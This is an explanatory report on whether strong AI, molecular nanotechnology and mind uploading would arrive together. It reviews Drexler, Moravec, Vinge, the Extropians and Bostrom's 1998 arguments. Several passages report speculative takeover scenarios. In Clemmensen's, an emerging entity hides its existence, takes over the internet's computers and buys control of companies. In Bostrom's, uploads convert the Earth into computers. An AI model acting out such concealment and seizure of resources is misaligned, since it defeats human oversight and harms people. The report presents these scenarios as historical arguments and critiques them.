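# Strong AI, molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading: whether they would arrive together

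## What the three technologies are and how they could be linked

Many writers on the future have expected strong AI, molecular nanotechnology and mind uploading to arrive at about the same time. Strong AI means machines that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people. Molecular nanotechnology means manufacturing things atom by atom, under the control of a program. Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Writers who expect all three together usually call the moment when the technologies arrive the Singularity, though the word has other meanings.

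The expectation that the three technologies would arrive together has long been common among transhumanists, who want to use technology to change the human body and mind. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a movement united by the belief that accelerating advances could converge on a single moment of transformation. Bostrom joined the movement in the 1990s and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and several of the definitions below are his. The question is whether anything besides shared enthusiasm links the three technologies.

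### When each technology would have arrived

Strong AI would have arrived when one system, or one family of systems, could take over nearly any work that people do by thinking, from bookkeeping to running a research programme. A machine can far outdo people at some tasks and still fail at others, so observers can disagree about whether it does "nearly any" such work, and therefore about when strong AI arrived. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, but nothing in this report depends on that claim.

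*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition covers any hardware, including living tissue, and leaves open whether the intellect is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do not outperform the best individuals at everything. Speed alone gives only a weak form of superintelligence. A human mind running a million times faster than usual would complete a year of thinking in about half a minute, but it would have only thoughts that a human could have.

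Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things with molecular machines that control where each atom goes. The nanotechnology already on sale lacks this control. Chip makers produce features a few nanometres wide, but they use light and etching, which act on enormous numbers of atoms at once. The central device in the proposal is the assembler, a molecular machine that could build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself, by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen sites (mechanosynthesis). Self-copying would make the technology economically important. If each assembler took a day to build another, one assembler would become about a billion after thirty days. Molecular nanotechnology would count as having arrived once an assembler had built a second assembler and then, on new instructions, something quite different. Pushing a few atoms into a pattern under a microscope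 would not be enough.

Mind uploading needs a whole brain emulation, which simulates a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, would supply only part of the data, because the simulation also needs data on how strong each connection is and how each cell responds. Uploading would arrive when a simulation had a particular person's memories, skills and character, so that people who knew her would recognise her in it. Whether she would have survived the process is a separate philosophical dispute.

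In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that a good enough brain emulation could in principle keep all of a person's beliefs and desires, but he expected cruder emulations, with distorted and only roughly human minds, to appear first.

An emulation of a capable person would by construction match human performance, so if it counts as strong AI, then "uploading leads to strong AI" is true by definition. The claim worth testing is that uploading would lead to AI that was not copied from a brain.

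### What people mean by the Singularity

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get a group of futurists to examine one version of the Singularity closely, that of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, explains, 34 people received invitations and thirteen sent comments, after which Vinge replied and an email list took up the argument for two weeks. Bostrom was one of the thirteen. His comment began by pulling apart three claims that travel under the one word:

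- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates an intellect far beyond the human.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which people today can foresee almost nothing.

None of these definitions mentions nanotechnology or uploading. Bostrom went on to argue that superintelligence and nanotechnology would each soon lead to the other, a claim that needed an argument because it does not follow from the meaning of "superintelligence".

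The three claims also have different implications for whether the technologies would arrive together. Verticality nearly implies that they would, because if all technology speeds up enormously, anything that is possible and not held up by some special obstacle should follow within a short time. The claim about superintelligence implies nothing about the other two technologies without an account of what the superintelligence would do and how fast. Unpredictability, taken strictly, rules out forecasting that the three would arrive together, because it holds that nothing beyond the Singularity can be foreseen, including assemblers and uploads.

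In a 1997 mailing-list post, Bostrom objected to Unpredictability because it makes the Singularity relative to the observer. If one person found a way to say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not happen for that person, even if explosive change were going on all around them.

Vinge's own position was very general. In the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he summed it up by saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the advances it produced would be harder for people to understand than past ones. He listed uploading among several possible routes to it, though the most conservative form of uploading would give only the weak, speeded-up kind of superhumanity. Hanson, exasperated, concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when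 we get superhumans."

A decade later the meanings had multiplied. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion, in which smart systems build smarter ones
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation
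- a crisis brought on by complexity
- the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow
- infinite progress in finite time, which hardly anyone defends

Assemblers and uploads are also missing from this list. Sandberg warned that writers often conflate elements that are likely, but not certain, to occur in parallel, which fairly describes how the three technologies get into the definition together.

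Writers link these technologies to the singularity in two ways. Some treat one of them as its trigger. The Long Now Foundation, in an account of Vinge's term "singularity", reports that nanotechnology enthusiasts expect the turning point to be "the assembler breakthrough", while others look to a convergence of computing and biotechnology. Other writers treat uploading as a possible consequence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides the hypothesis into a quantity (the general intelligence of AI systems), a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will end in a break in human history. Uploading appears only in the discussion of that break, as something AI might become able to do for every living person if things go well.

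Recent uses of the word "singularity" are even further from meaning all three technologies together. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Both were talking about progress in AI, at a time when nobody had built a molecular assembler or uploaded a person.

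### Four ways for technologies to go together

At least four explanations could account for two technologies appearing within a few years of each other, or for people expecting them to. These explanations support very different forecasts.

A prerequisite link means that people cannot build one technology until they have the other. Satellite navigation, for example, needs satellites. Such a link fixes the order in which the two technologies arrive but does little to determine the time between them. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and the American GPS network reached full operation in 1995.

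In an accelerating link, one technology speeds up the development of another that would have come anyway. Boeing's engineers drew the 747 on paper in the 1960s and designed the 777 on computers around 1990. Computers made the work quicker, but engineers could design jet airliners without them.

Two technologies have a common cause when a third factor advances both. Cheap, light lithium-ion batteries made electric bicycles and cordless vacuum cleaners practical, though neither product helped anyone invent the other. For strong AI, nanotechnology and uploading, the obvious candidate is cheaper computing, which lets people train larger AI systems, simulate more molecules and run bigger models of brains. But a common cause makes technologies arrive together only if they need similar amounts of it. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, and uploading needed a thousand times as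 much computing power as strong AI, uploading would arrive about twenty years later.

Two technologies are merely associated when the only connection between them is in people's minds, because the same people hope for both. The 1962 cartoon series *The Jetsons* gave one family video calls and a flying car. Only video calls became common, and the engineering gave no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

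One way to tell these links apart is to imagine that the first technology never comes. If it is a prerequisite for the second, the second never comes either. If it only accelerates the second, the second comes later. If the two share a common cause or are merely associated, the second comes when it would have anyway.

### The six directed links

Links have a direction. Satellites are a prerequisite for satellite navigation and not the other way round, so "strong AI and nanotechnology go together" is really two claims, and three technologies give six:

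- From strong AI to nanotechnology: AI systems would design assemblers, and plan the chemistry for building the first ones, faster than human engineers could.
- From nanotechnology to strong AI: assemblers would build computers so powerful and cheap that wasteful methods of creating intelligence became affordable.
- From strong AI to uploading: AI systems would invent better brain scanners, trace the wiring in the images and work out how to model the cells.
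- From uploading to strong AI: programmers could experiment on a running brain and borrow its principles, and fast copies of AI researchers could join in the work.
- From nanotechnology to uploading: molecular machines would record the fine structure of a brain, perhaps from inside it, and assemblers would build the hardware to run the result.
- From uploading to nanotechnology: thousands of copies of a few gifted engineers would work on assemblers at high speed.

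As stated, all six are accelerating links. Showing that any of them is a prerequisite would take a further argument, for instance that only molecular machines could ever scan a brain in enough detail. Bostrom said in The Conversation that whole brain emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. If he is right, uploading does not have to wait for strong AI to supply a theory of the mind.

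The six links are less independent than they look. The four that start from strong AI or uploading depend largely on the assumption that more and faster thinkers would greatly speed up research. If laboratory work limits the pace of research instead, all four are weaker. The two that start from nanotechnology depend on it providing better hardware and instruments.

The arrival of one technology could also delay another. Cheap strong AI might remove the commercial reason for uploading anybody, since a firm that can rent a capable AI system has little need for a copied engineer. Uploading would then take longer to develop, at least while people still had to pay for the research.

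### Coupled technologies, and the lag between them

Bostrom's 2014 book calls the strongest kind of connection *technology coupling*. Two technologies are coupled when their timing is predictably related because developing one robustly tends to lead to the other. One may be a necessary precursor of the other, or an application or next step so obvious that somebody is bound to take it. Sharing a common cause is not enough, because then neither technology leads to the other.

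His main example links two of the three technologies. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter, describes brain emulation as coupled with neuromorphic AI, which borrows working principles from the brain without copying any individual brain. People trying to build an emulation may learn enough along the way to build neuromorphic AI instead, even if they never finish the emulation. Uploading research could therefore lead to AI, but this gives no reason to expect uploads soon, because the rest of the emulation project might take decades or lose its funding.

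Two technologies can both be possible, and even rest on the same principle, yet arrive a century or more apart. People were apparently flying paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but nobody went up in a hot-air balloon until 1783. Luggage and wheels had both existed for a very long time before wheeled suitcases went on sale in the 1970s. An argument that assemblers break no law of physics, or that a brain is a physical system a computer could simulate, may be sound, but it doesn't show when either technology would arrive.

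For the three technologies to arrive as a package, the lag between the arrival of one and the arrival of another that it helps to bring about must be short. A toy calculation shows that this lag depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If uploading is 100 years of research away at the ordinary pace, and strong AI then makes all of that research a hundred times faster, the lag is one year. But if ten of those hundred years consist of experiments and construction that no amount of thinking can hurry, only the other ninety shrink, to less than a year, and the lag is nearly eleven years. Even if the AI made the research a thousand times faster, the lag would still be more than ten years.

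The numbers are invented, and real estimates are scarce. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, urges forecasters to estimate how long an advanced AI would need to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would use, and complains that almost nobody is doing so.

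## How three separate proposals became one expected event

The expectation that the three technologies would arrive together grew out of three works on different subjects. The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described mind uploading in *Mind Children* (1988), and in 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote the essay that made "the Singularity" a common term. Each writer also discussed the technologies outside his own subject, but none argued that all three would arrive together.

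### Drexler's thinking machines

An assembler can build only what somebody has designed, and designing a machine with billions of precisely placed atoms is a lot of work. Drexler brought AI into his book, in a chapter on thinking machines, mainly as a way to do that work. He divided the field into technical AI, which would understand the physical world as engineers do, and social AI, which would understand people. His argument depended only on technical AI, which he thought had already begun to develop. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had won a spaceship war game tournament with very odd fleets and had also come up with a new electronic device. Drexler expected later programs like it to help design molecular machines and so bring the first assemblers sooner.

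He also argued for the opposite link, from assemblers to AI. Experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which respond in thousandths of a second. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at less than 100 metres per second. Drexler used the smaller ratio to estimate that a brain-like electronic device would run about a million times as fast as a brain. Because brains learn partly by rewiring themselves, he imagined a molecular computer and assemblers beside every switch, changing it as experience changes a synapse. His cautious version was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and cooled by a heavy flow of water. In ten seconds it would do as much design work as a human engineer does in a year. It would send its designs over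 data lines to assemblers, which would build them for testing.

Drexler expected AI and assemblers to improve each other, and concluded that many fields would soon reach the limits set by physical law. But his numbers only show how fast brain-like hardware could run once somebody knew how to wire and program it. Running a million times faster would not correct the designs of a machine with the wrong program.

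The chapter barely touches on uploading. The sapphire block copies the general plan of a brain, and the chapter describes no scan of a particular person. Drexler hoped instead that molecular machines would repair people's damaged cells, perhaps even in patients frozen after death.

### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec knew Drexler's proposal from the start, since Moravec's *Book Review* (1986) of *Engines of Creation* appeared in the magazine Technology Review within months of the book. His own thought experiment relies on quite different machinery. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, takes the reader through an operation on a patient who stays awake throughout:

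1. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. Magnetic resonance measurements map the chemistry of the top few millimetres, while antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons.
2. Using these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains are organised, the surgeon writes a program that models the layer, runs it on a computer beside the table, and tunes it until its signals match those of the real tissue almost perfectly.
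3. The patient gets a button. While she presses it, electrodes override the layer and feed in the simulation's output instead. She should notice no difference.
4. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells, and moves down to the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. The surgeon lifts its hand out, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

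The story assumes that strong AI, or something close to it, exists before the first mind is uploaded. The surgeon has to write an accurate model of brain tissue it has never seen, layer after layer, within one operation, which no human programmer could do. The story also assumes that somebody has already worked out the general architecture of the brain and built scanners far better than any that existed.

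Moravec's operation does not clearly require molecular nanotechnology. The surgeon's hand contains "microscopic machinery", but nothing has to be manufactured atom by atom. Moravec did expect engineering to shrink to the atomic scale and merge with biotechnology, but he was explaining what future robots would be made of. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another version of the operation, in which the surgeon treats clumps of about 100 neurons using magnetic resonance, radio and ultrasound. He also proposed a method without brain surgery, in which a computer worn like a pair of glasses monitors its owner for most of her life, learns to imitate her, and takes over when she dies.

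A retelling called *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes an operation much closer to Drexler's nanotechnology. The surgeon's arm branches repeatedly until it ends in billions of sensitive, nanometre-scale fingers. The arm resembles the "robot bush", another imaginary machine in *Mind Children*, so the branching design may have been Moravec's own idea before it became part of the surgery. But a reader who read about uploading in this version would naturally think it had to wait for nanotechnology.

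Moravec also explained why anyone would want the operation. He expected machines to overtake people, and he saw uploading as a way to keep up with them rather than spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". On his account, strong AI would give everyone a personal reason to be uploaded, even if it removed the commercial reason.

Moravec expected hardware that could match the brain fairly soon. Computer vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to do the work of a retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match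 the brain around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

The same computer could run either a robot's mind or a patient's, so cheap computing could help bring about both strong AI and uploading, though not necessarily at the same time. The estimate counts the computing needed to do the retina's job, finding spots, lines and movement in a television picture, by any method that works. The surgeon's program has to reproduce the signals of one particular brain, which could take far more. Moravec seems to have noticed the problem, because in *Dualism Through Reductionism* the surgeon sometimes merges several simulated clumps into one more efficient program. Nobody knew how far such merging could go. If it could not go far, strong AI would become affordable well before uploading.

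### Vinge's argument without the other two

For Vinge, everything turned on minds. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper first given at a symposium sponsored by NASA, named four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
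- biological improvements to the human brain

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His list of ways it might arise includes neither assemblers nor uploads, and the rest of his argument doesn't need them, so someone who thinks both are impossible could still accept it. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. A greater intelligence would run such trials faster still, and could invent an even greater intelligence.

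Vinge cited both earlier writers for limited purposes. He credited Drexler with showing how far technical improvement might go, but disagreed with him about whether people could safely confine a superhuman machine. He took the trend in computer hardware from Moravec. Near the end, he mentioned the copying and merging of minds as a feature of life after the Singularity. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which would describe a world full of assemblers and ordinary human minds.

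Nanotechnology could still matter to this argument by supplying better computers, which three of Vinge's four routes depend on. He reported that at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do so much computation that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At Moravec's rate of progress, the smaller gap would close in twenty years and the larger in nearly seventy. Vinge thought that in the second case hardware might stop improving before closing the gap, and the Singularity might never come. Drexler's molecular computers would be an obvious remedy, but Vinge left them out.

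Five years later, Vinge narrowed his thesis to two claims in *Singularity* (1998), a reply that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list on 16 September of that year. The claims were that superhuman intelligence was plausible before long and that its advances would be harder to understand than past ones. Given those, he added, the form of the later world was "not at all specified or restricted". He enjoyed speculating about it, and said that his scenarios often conflicted.

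In the same message, Vinge ranked the possibilities as he saw them that week. He ranked a very sudden takeoff in finely distributed computer systems first. His second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He tied two for third: the amplification of human intelligence, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become one superorganism. Uploading was not among these four, though Vinge liked that it avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. In his separate answers to the commentators, he called his version of the Singularity "a limited notion". He agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology alone would not bring it about, because he thought design problems would become so complex that progress would level off.

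### How the Extropians joined them

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group that formed around *Extropy*, a magazine Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. The Observer (1995) called them a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, members included Drexler, Bostrom, Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. So the same people often read about nanotechnology, AI and uploading, and they read the same few books. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists ten books that cover the basics, including *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

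In the FAQ's answer on uploading, Krieger and colleagues wrote that nanotechnology would supply much better computers, as well as tools for examining a living brain without destroying it. They thought that together these should make it feasible to model a person's nervous system, neuron by neuron if necessary, and they cited Moravec for the claim that such a model would have the same personality as the original. They then described gradually replacing the brain's neurons with tiny computers, each doing the work of one cell. This is Moravec's operation with Drexler's machines in place of the surgeon. Neither man had spelled out this link in the best-known account of his own technology.

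This is still an accelerating link, because the FAQ gives a reason to think that nanotechnology would make uploading easier, but none to think that every other kind of scanner would fail. Its dates don't tie the technologies together either. The common guess of about 2035 for the Singularity rests on computing power alone. The estimate was that a brain handled about 50,000 times as much information as the computers a firm could buy for the cost of hiring one engineer. With computing power per dollar doubling every two years or so, that gap would close in about 32 years. For nanotechnology, the FAQ gives one writer's personal guess of 20 or 25 years, made on separate grounds.

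Anders Sandberg's definition of the Singularity, written in this circle, joined them more closely. Nanotechnology Now's *extropian sites* lists it among entries from the Lextropicon, the Extropians' dictionary of their own terms. Sandberg defined the Singularity as a point or short period in which humanity's self-guided development speeds up enormously, "powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. In Vinge's essay, superhuman intelligence drives the change and other inventions follow from it. Sandberg included uploading only as a possible cause, but he listed nanotechnology as a cause alongside AI, so anyone who learned the word from his definition would take nanotechnology to be part of its meaning.

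Sandberg did not present this as a forecast or argue that the four would mature at the same time. He also took a broad view of what belonged with the Singularity. When somebody on the list asked for a glossary, Sandberg (1997), in *REQUEST*, suggested 21 related terms, including AI, nanotechnology and "infomorph" (a mind that exists as pure information), but also "nootropics" (smart drugs). By August 1998 the selection had narrowed. A draft introduction to transhumanism that Bostrom (1998) posted to the list explained nanotechnology, superintelligence and uploading one after another. It left out cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, because the document was already rather long.

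People who agreed on the list of technologies still disagreed about why to expect them. Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and disputed in *Singularity*. Hanson had invited both Drexler and Moravec to comment on Vinge's idea that year, but neither was among the thirteen who did. They therefore missed the most public chance to explain how their proposals fitted together, a few years before Ray Kurzweil's bestselling version gave dates for them.

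### Which author asserted which link

Drexler asserted two of the six directed links: AI would speed up the design of assemblers, and assemblers would build much faster hardware for AI. In Moravec's story, strong AI leads to uploading because a very capable robot performs the operation and the rise of such robots gives people a reason to want it. Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress in general. That would include progress toward assemblers and uploads if they are possible, but his argument did not depend on either. The Extropian FAQ states the link from nanotechnology to uploading most plainly.

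The two remaining links start from uploading, and none of the three founding texts argues for either. Drexler's tireless engineers were machines rather than uploaded people. Moravec recommended that AI researchers look at animal nervous systems for hints, but they could do that without uploading anybody.

The founders also differed on the lag. Vinge thought the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and Drexler expected a great leap soon after assemblers had built fast AI. Moravec expected superb artificial intellects to be on sale by about 2030, but *After Life* gives no date for the uploading operation.

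## Bostrom's 1998 argument that each technology would soon bring the others

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued in two short texts of 1998 that the first of the technologies to arrive would soon bring the others. Drexler, Moravec and Vinge had not made this argument. One text is a comment on Vinge's Singularity, written for Hanson's discussion. The other is "The nanotech-uploading argument", a message he sent to the Extropians' list on 8 September.

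### Whichever comes first

In his comment, Bostrom singled out superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology as more important than all other technologies. He left open which would come first, but believed that either "would fairly soon lead to the other".

Bostrom said in one sentence that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997, revised September 1998) added only that a superhuman AI could tell people how to do it. In the same essay, he wrote that early studies suggested nanomachines were compatible with known physics, so he thought the remaining problem was to make the first ones without any nanomechanical tools. An AI might well think of a sequence of cruder tools that would lead to an assembler. Somebody would still have to build each tool and get it working, and Bostrom did not estimate how long that would take.

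Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence because assemblers would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. People would then need software to run on them. They might create a mind from scratch with neural networks, genetic algorithms or, less probably, classical AI. Bostrom's intuition was that this would succeed fairly soon once the hardware existed, perhaps in as little as a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. They might instead upload outstanding people and run the uploads at high speed.

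If creating a mind from scratch proved very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploads, which would be superintelligent only in the weak sense of thinking faster than humans. If uploading failed too, the Singularity would have to wait until somebody solved either problem. Bostrom thus allowed that the world might have assemblers but neither strong AI nor uploads for an unknown length of time.

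He also considered what would happen if only one of the two technologies arrived. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the 1990s but no Singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain a huge task. Even the switch to making most things with nanotechnology would presumably take several years. With superintelligence alone, there might still be a Singularity. Nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thought and experience. In his account, superintelligence matters more, and nanotechnology mainly determines how fast the physical world changes.

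Futurists were already discussing the general idea. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) thought that nanotechnology, genetic engineering, neural implants or AI could each set off the Singularity. The resulting entity could then develop the other technologies whenever it chose. If it kept its existence secret at first, people would think that all the technologies had matured at the same time.

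Clemmensen also estimated some of the lags. He expected the entity to begin as a partnership between people and networked computers, and to make full use of the internet's computers within hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and have them make automated machine tools, as a step towards assemblers. He thought even a human-level intelligence could manage this stage in three weeks at most. This estimate is very optimistic, since factories often wait months for a single custom-built machine.

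### From the first upload to the end of the day

Bostrom argued in his September message that the Singularity did not depend on how long it would take to write the software for a superintelligence, which nobody knew. An upload would need no new theory of intelligence, and if nanotechnology supplied a fast enough computer, he reasoned, a human mind running on it would be superintelligent enough for the Singularity.

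Bostrom gave the argument in one paragraph, which breaks down into six steps:

| Step | Kind of claim | Time Bostrom gave |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a general assembler | Physics (is it possible?) and engineering (can people build it?) | By about 2050 |
| People use nanotechnology to upload human brains | Engineering | None |
| Assemblers build a computer with a million times the processing power of a brain | Physics and engineering | None |
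| The best human minds run on such computers at a million times normal speed | Engineering | None |
| The uploads design better computers, testing their ideas in a molecular laboratory | Assumption about lag | Within a day |
| The uploads collect raw materials and build themselves larger computers | Assumption about lag | Within the same day |

After that, if they wished, the uploads could quickly turn the Earth into more computers and launch self-copying space probes.

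A mind running a million times faster than normal would experience a million days, or about 2,700 years, in one day, so Bostrom's figure of "more than two thousand" years is right. The factor of a million, which comes from Drexler's design for a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube, is less certain. In a later paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom put the cube's speed at 10²¹ instructions per second, not counting the equipment for power and cooling.

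The cube's speed advantage over a brain depends on how much computing a brain needs. Bostrom gave two estimates in his paper on superintelligence. The lower, 10¹⁴ operations per second, came from Moravec's work on the retina. At that figure, one cube could run a mind ten million times faster than life, and the mind would experience 27,000 years in a day. The higher estimate, 10¹⁷, was for simulating every neuron separately, and would reduce this to 27 years. In 2005 he added a third estimate, about 2 × 10¹⁹, for simulating a whole brain at the much finer level of detail used by the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. One cube could then run a mind only fifty times faster than life, so the mind would experience fifty days in a day.

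It is safer to use the higher figures for an upload, as for the patient of Moravec's surgeon. But Bostrom thought brain simulations would be fairly easy to divide among many processors, and assemblers could make many cubes. The uploads could still be extremely fast, unless delays in passing signals between the cubes became a problem.

The last step requires a lot of physical construction. For one assembler to become a billion within 24 hours, the population would have to double every 48 minutes. Some bacteria double in about twenty minutes, so that rate is not absurd. At the bacterial rate, a single assembler with the mass of a bacterium would grow into roughly a tonne of assemblers in twenty hours. That assumes unlimited materials and energy and a way to remove the heat, which the uploads could not arrange by thinking alone.

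A more serious gap is that Bostrom gave no figure for the time between the first assembler and the first upload. His 24 hours begin when fast uploads are already running, so they leave out all the work of scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and modelling the cells. He concluded that the Singularity might come before uploading but no later, which could be true even if uploading came a century after the first assembler.

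The message also describes no AI built from scratch, since the uploads improve their computers rather than their minds. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested that once an upload existed, it might be possible to improve its architecture until it was better than a human mind as well as faster.

### How soon uploads would follow assemblers

The previous August, Bostrom had written in his draft introduction to transhumanism that nanotechnology could do the scanning for uploading. Others on the list disagreed about how closely the two technologies were connected. Yudkowsky thought uploading needed nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would have used it long before then to reduce the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo". Peter McCluskey, another commentator on Vinge, replied that the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had a fairly convincing plan for uploading that needed almost nothing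 beyond the technology of 1998, and that the main thing missing was money.

Neither view supports the idea that uploads would quickly follow assemblers. If Yudkowsky was right, the interval would be long enough for a catastrophe to happen before uploads arrived, and if Merkle's plan was sound, uploads might arrive before assemblers.

A few months earlier, Clemmensen had taken a position between them. Many proposed uploading methods relied on nanotechnology to read the brain's state, or to connect the brain to a computer during a gradual replacement, so he expected nanotechnology to come first. But he thought uploading would also need much more computing power and major advances in fields such as neurophysiology. Even with computers and instruments built by assemblers, neurophysiologists would have to find out which features of a cell a simulation must copy, and that could take years of experiments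 on living tissue.

### Fast minds and slow experiments

Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he denied that speeding it up would transform the world overnight. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that superfast minds would still have to wait for the results of experiments and depend on slower minds for cooperation and money. A few of them would make little difference, and even millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden break. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see gains in productivity, because firms first had to reorganise their work.

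Bostrom's message, sent after More's comment had appeared, contains an answer to the point about experiments. The uploads would run a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, so they would not have to wait for people to test things for them. This is a good answer for some experiments. To a mind running a million times faster than normal, a reaction that takes a millionth of a second seems to take one second, but a cell culture that needs a day to grow seems to take 2,700 years. The uploads could therefore improve molecular machines very quickly, while research on living tissue, or on anything large, would go little faster than before.

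Yudkowsky wrote that, all else being equal, progress is proportional to processor speed, provided that problem-solving is the main bottleneck or that the tools for handling matter work on the same timescale as the thinkers. Bostrom's uploads meet that condition only because assemblers already exist in his scenario. More made an exception for that case, saying that physical change would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came before the superintelligence. If strong AI comes first, it has no molecular laboratory, and More's objection applies in full. People still disagree about how much experiments would slow AI research of this kind.

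In a footnote to *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom called his own step from nanotechnology to superhuman AI "very oversimplified". To a mind sped up a million times, a three-second remark from a colleague would seem to last more than a month. He thought this would cause psychological problems and make sensory input hard to interpret, so simply copying a brain and speeding up the copy would not work. He believed there were better ways and referred readers to Drexler.

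Bryan Moss replied to Bostrom's September message two days later, doubting that anyone could speed up an upload at all. He wrote that chaos seemed to play an important role in the brain and that computers are bad at simulating chaotic systems. He suggested that minds might need a quite different kind of machine, perhaps an analogue one, in which timing matters so much that an upload would have to run at the same speed as everybody else. The chaos objection is weaker than it looks, because chaos makes it hard to predict exactly what a particular brain will do next, but an upload only has to behave as that person might have behaved. Whether timing matters that much is an open engineering question, and if Moss is right, uploads would get no extra years of thought.

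Moss also asked how many uploads the argument needed, since he doubted that one person, even with unlimited time, could recreate a whole society's achievements. Part of the answer was in Bostrom's August draft, where he wrote that uploads could multiply very quickly by copying themselves. But a thousand copies of one engineer would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. Creating something like a research community would require scanning a large and varied group of people.

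### One jump, or faster growth

Hanson objected on economic grounds. He argued in his comment that faster minds would make anything that requires thinking cheaper and give world output a one-time boost, but that this is no reason to expect faster growth afterwards. He added that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up progress in computer chips, because the engineers' tasks had also become harder.

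The day before Bostrom's message, Hanson called timing the central issue and gave two historical reasons to doubt that faster processors mean faster progress. The first was that progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. The second was that computers became vastly faster in the twentieth century but progress hardly sped up. Yudkowsky replied to the second reason that computers' speed had made no difference because they were not yet intelligent, and that it would make a difference once they were.

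Hanson's objection counts more against explosive growth than against the claim that the technologies would arrive together. If uploads did centuries of research in their first week and progress then returned to its old pace, that one jump might still be enough to produce strong AI in a world that already had assemblers and uploads. The three technologies would then arrive together without a lasting change in the growth rate.

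On 27 September Hanson conceded a good deal. He said he had never claimed that the Singularity would not happen, only that nobody had given a coherent argument for it. The best argument he knew was that the world economy had taken less and less time to double, a pattern which suggested that within a few decades it would double about every two years. Growth might speed up this much, he added, because uploads or AI would remove a limit on the labour force, which can otherwise grow only as fast as the population.

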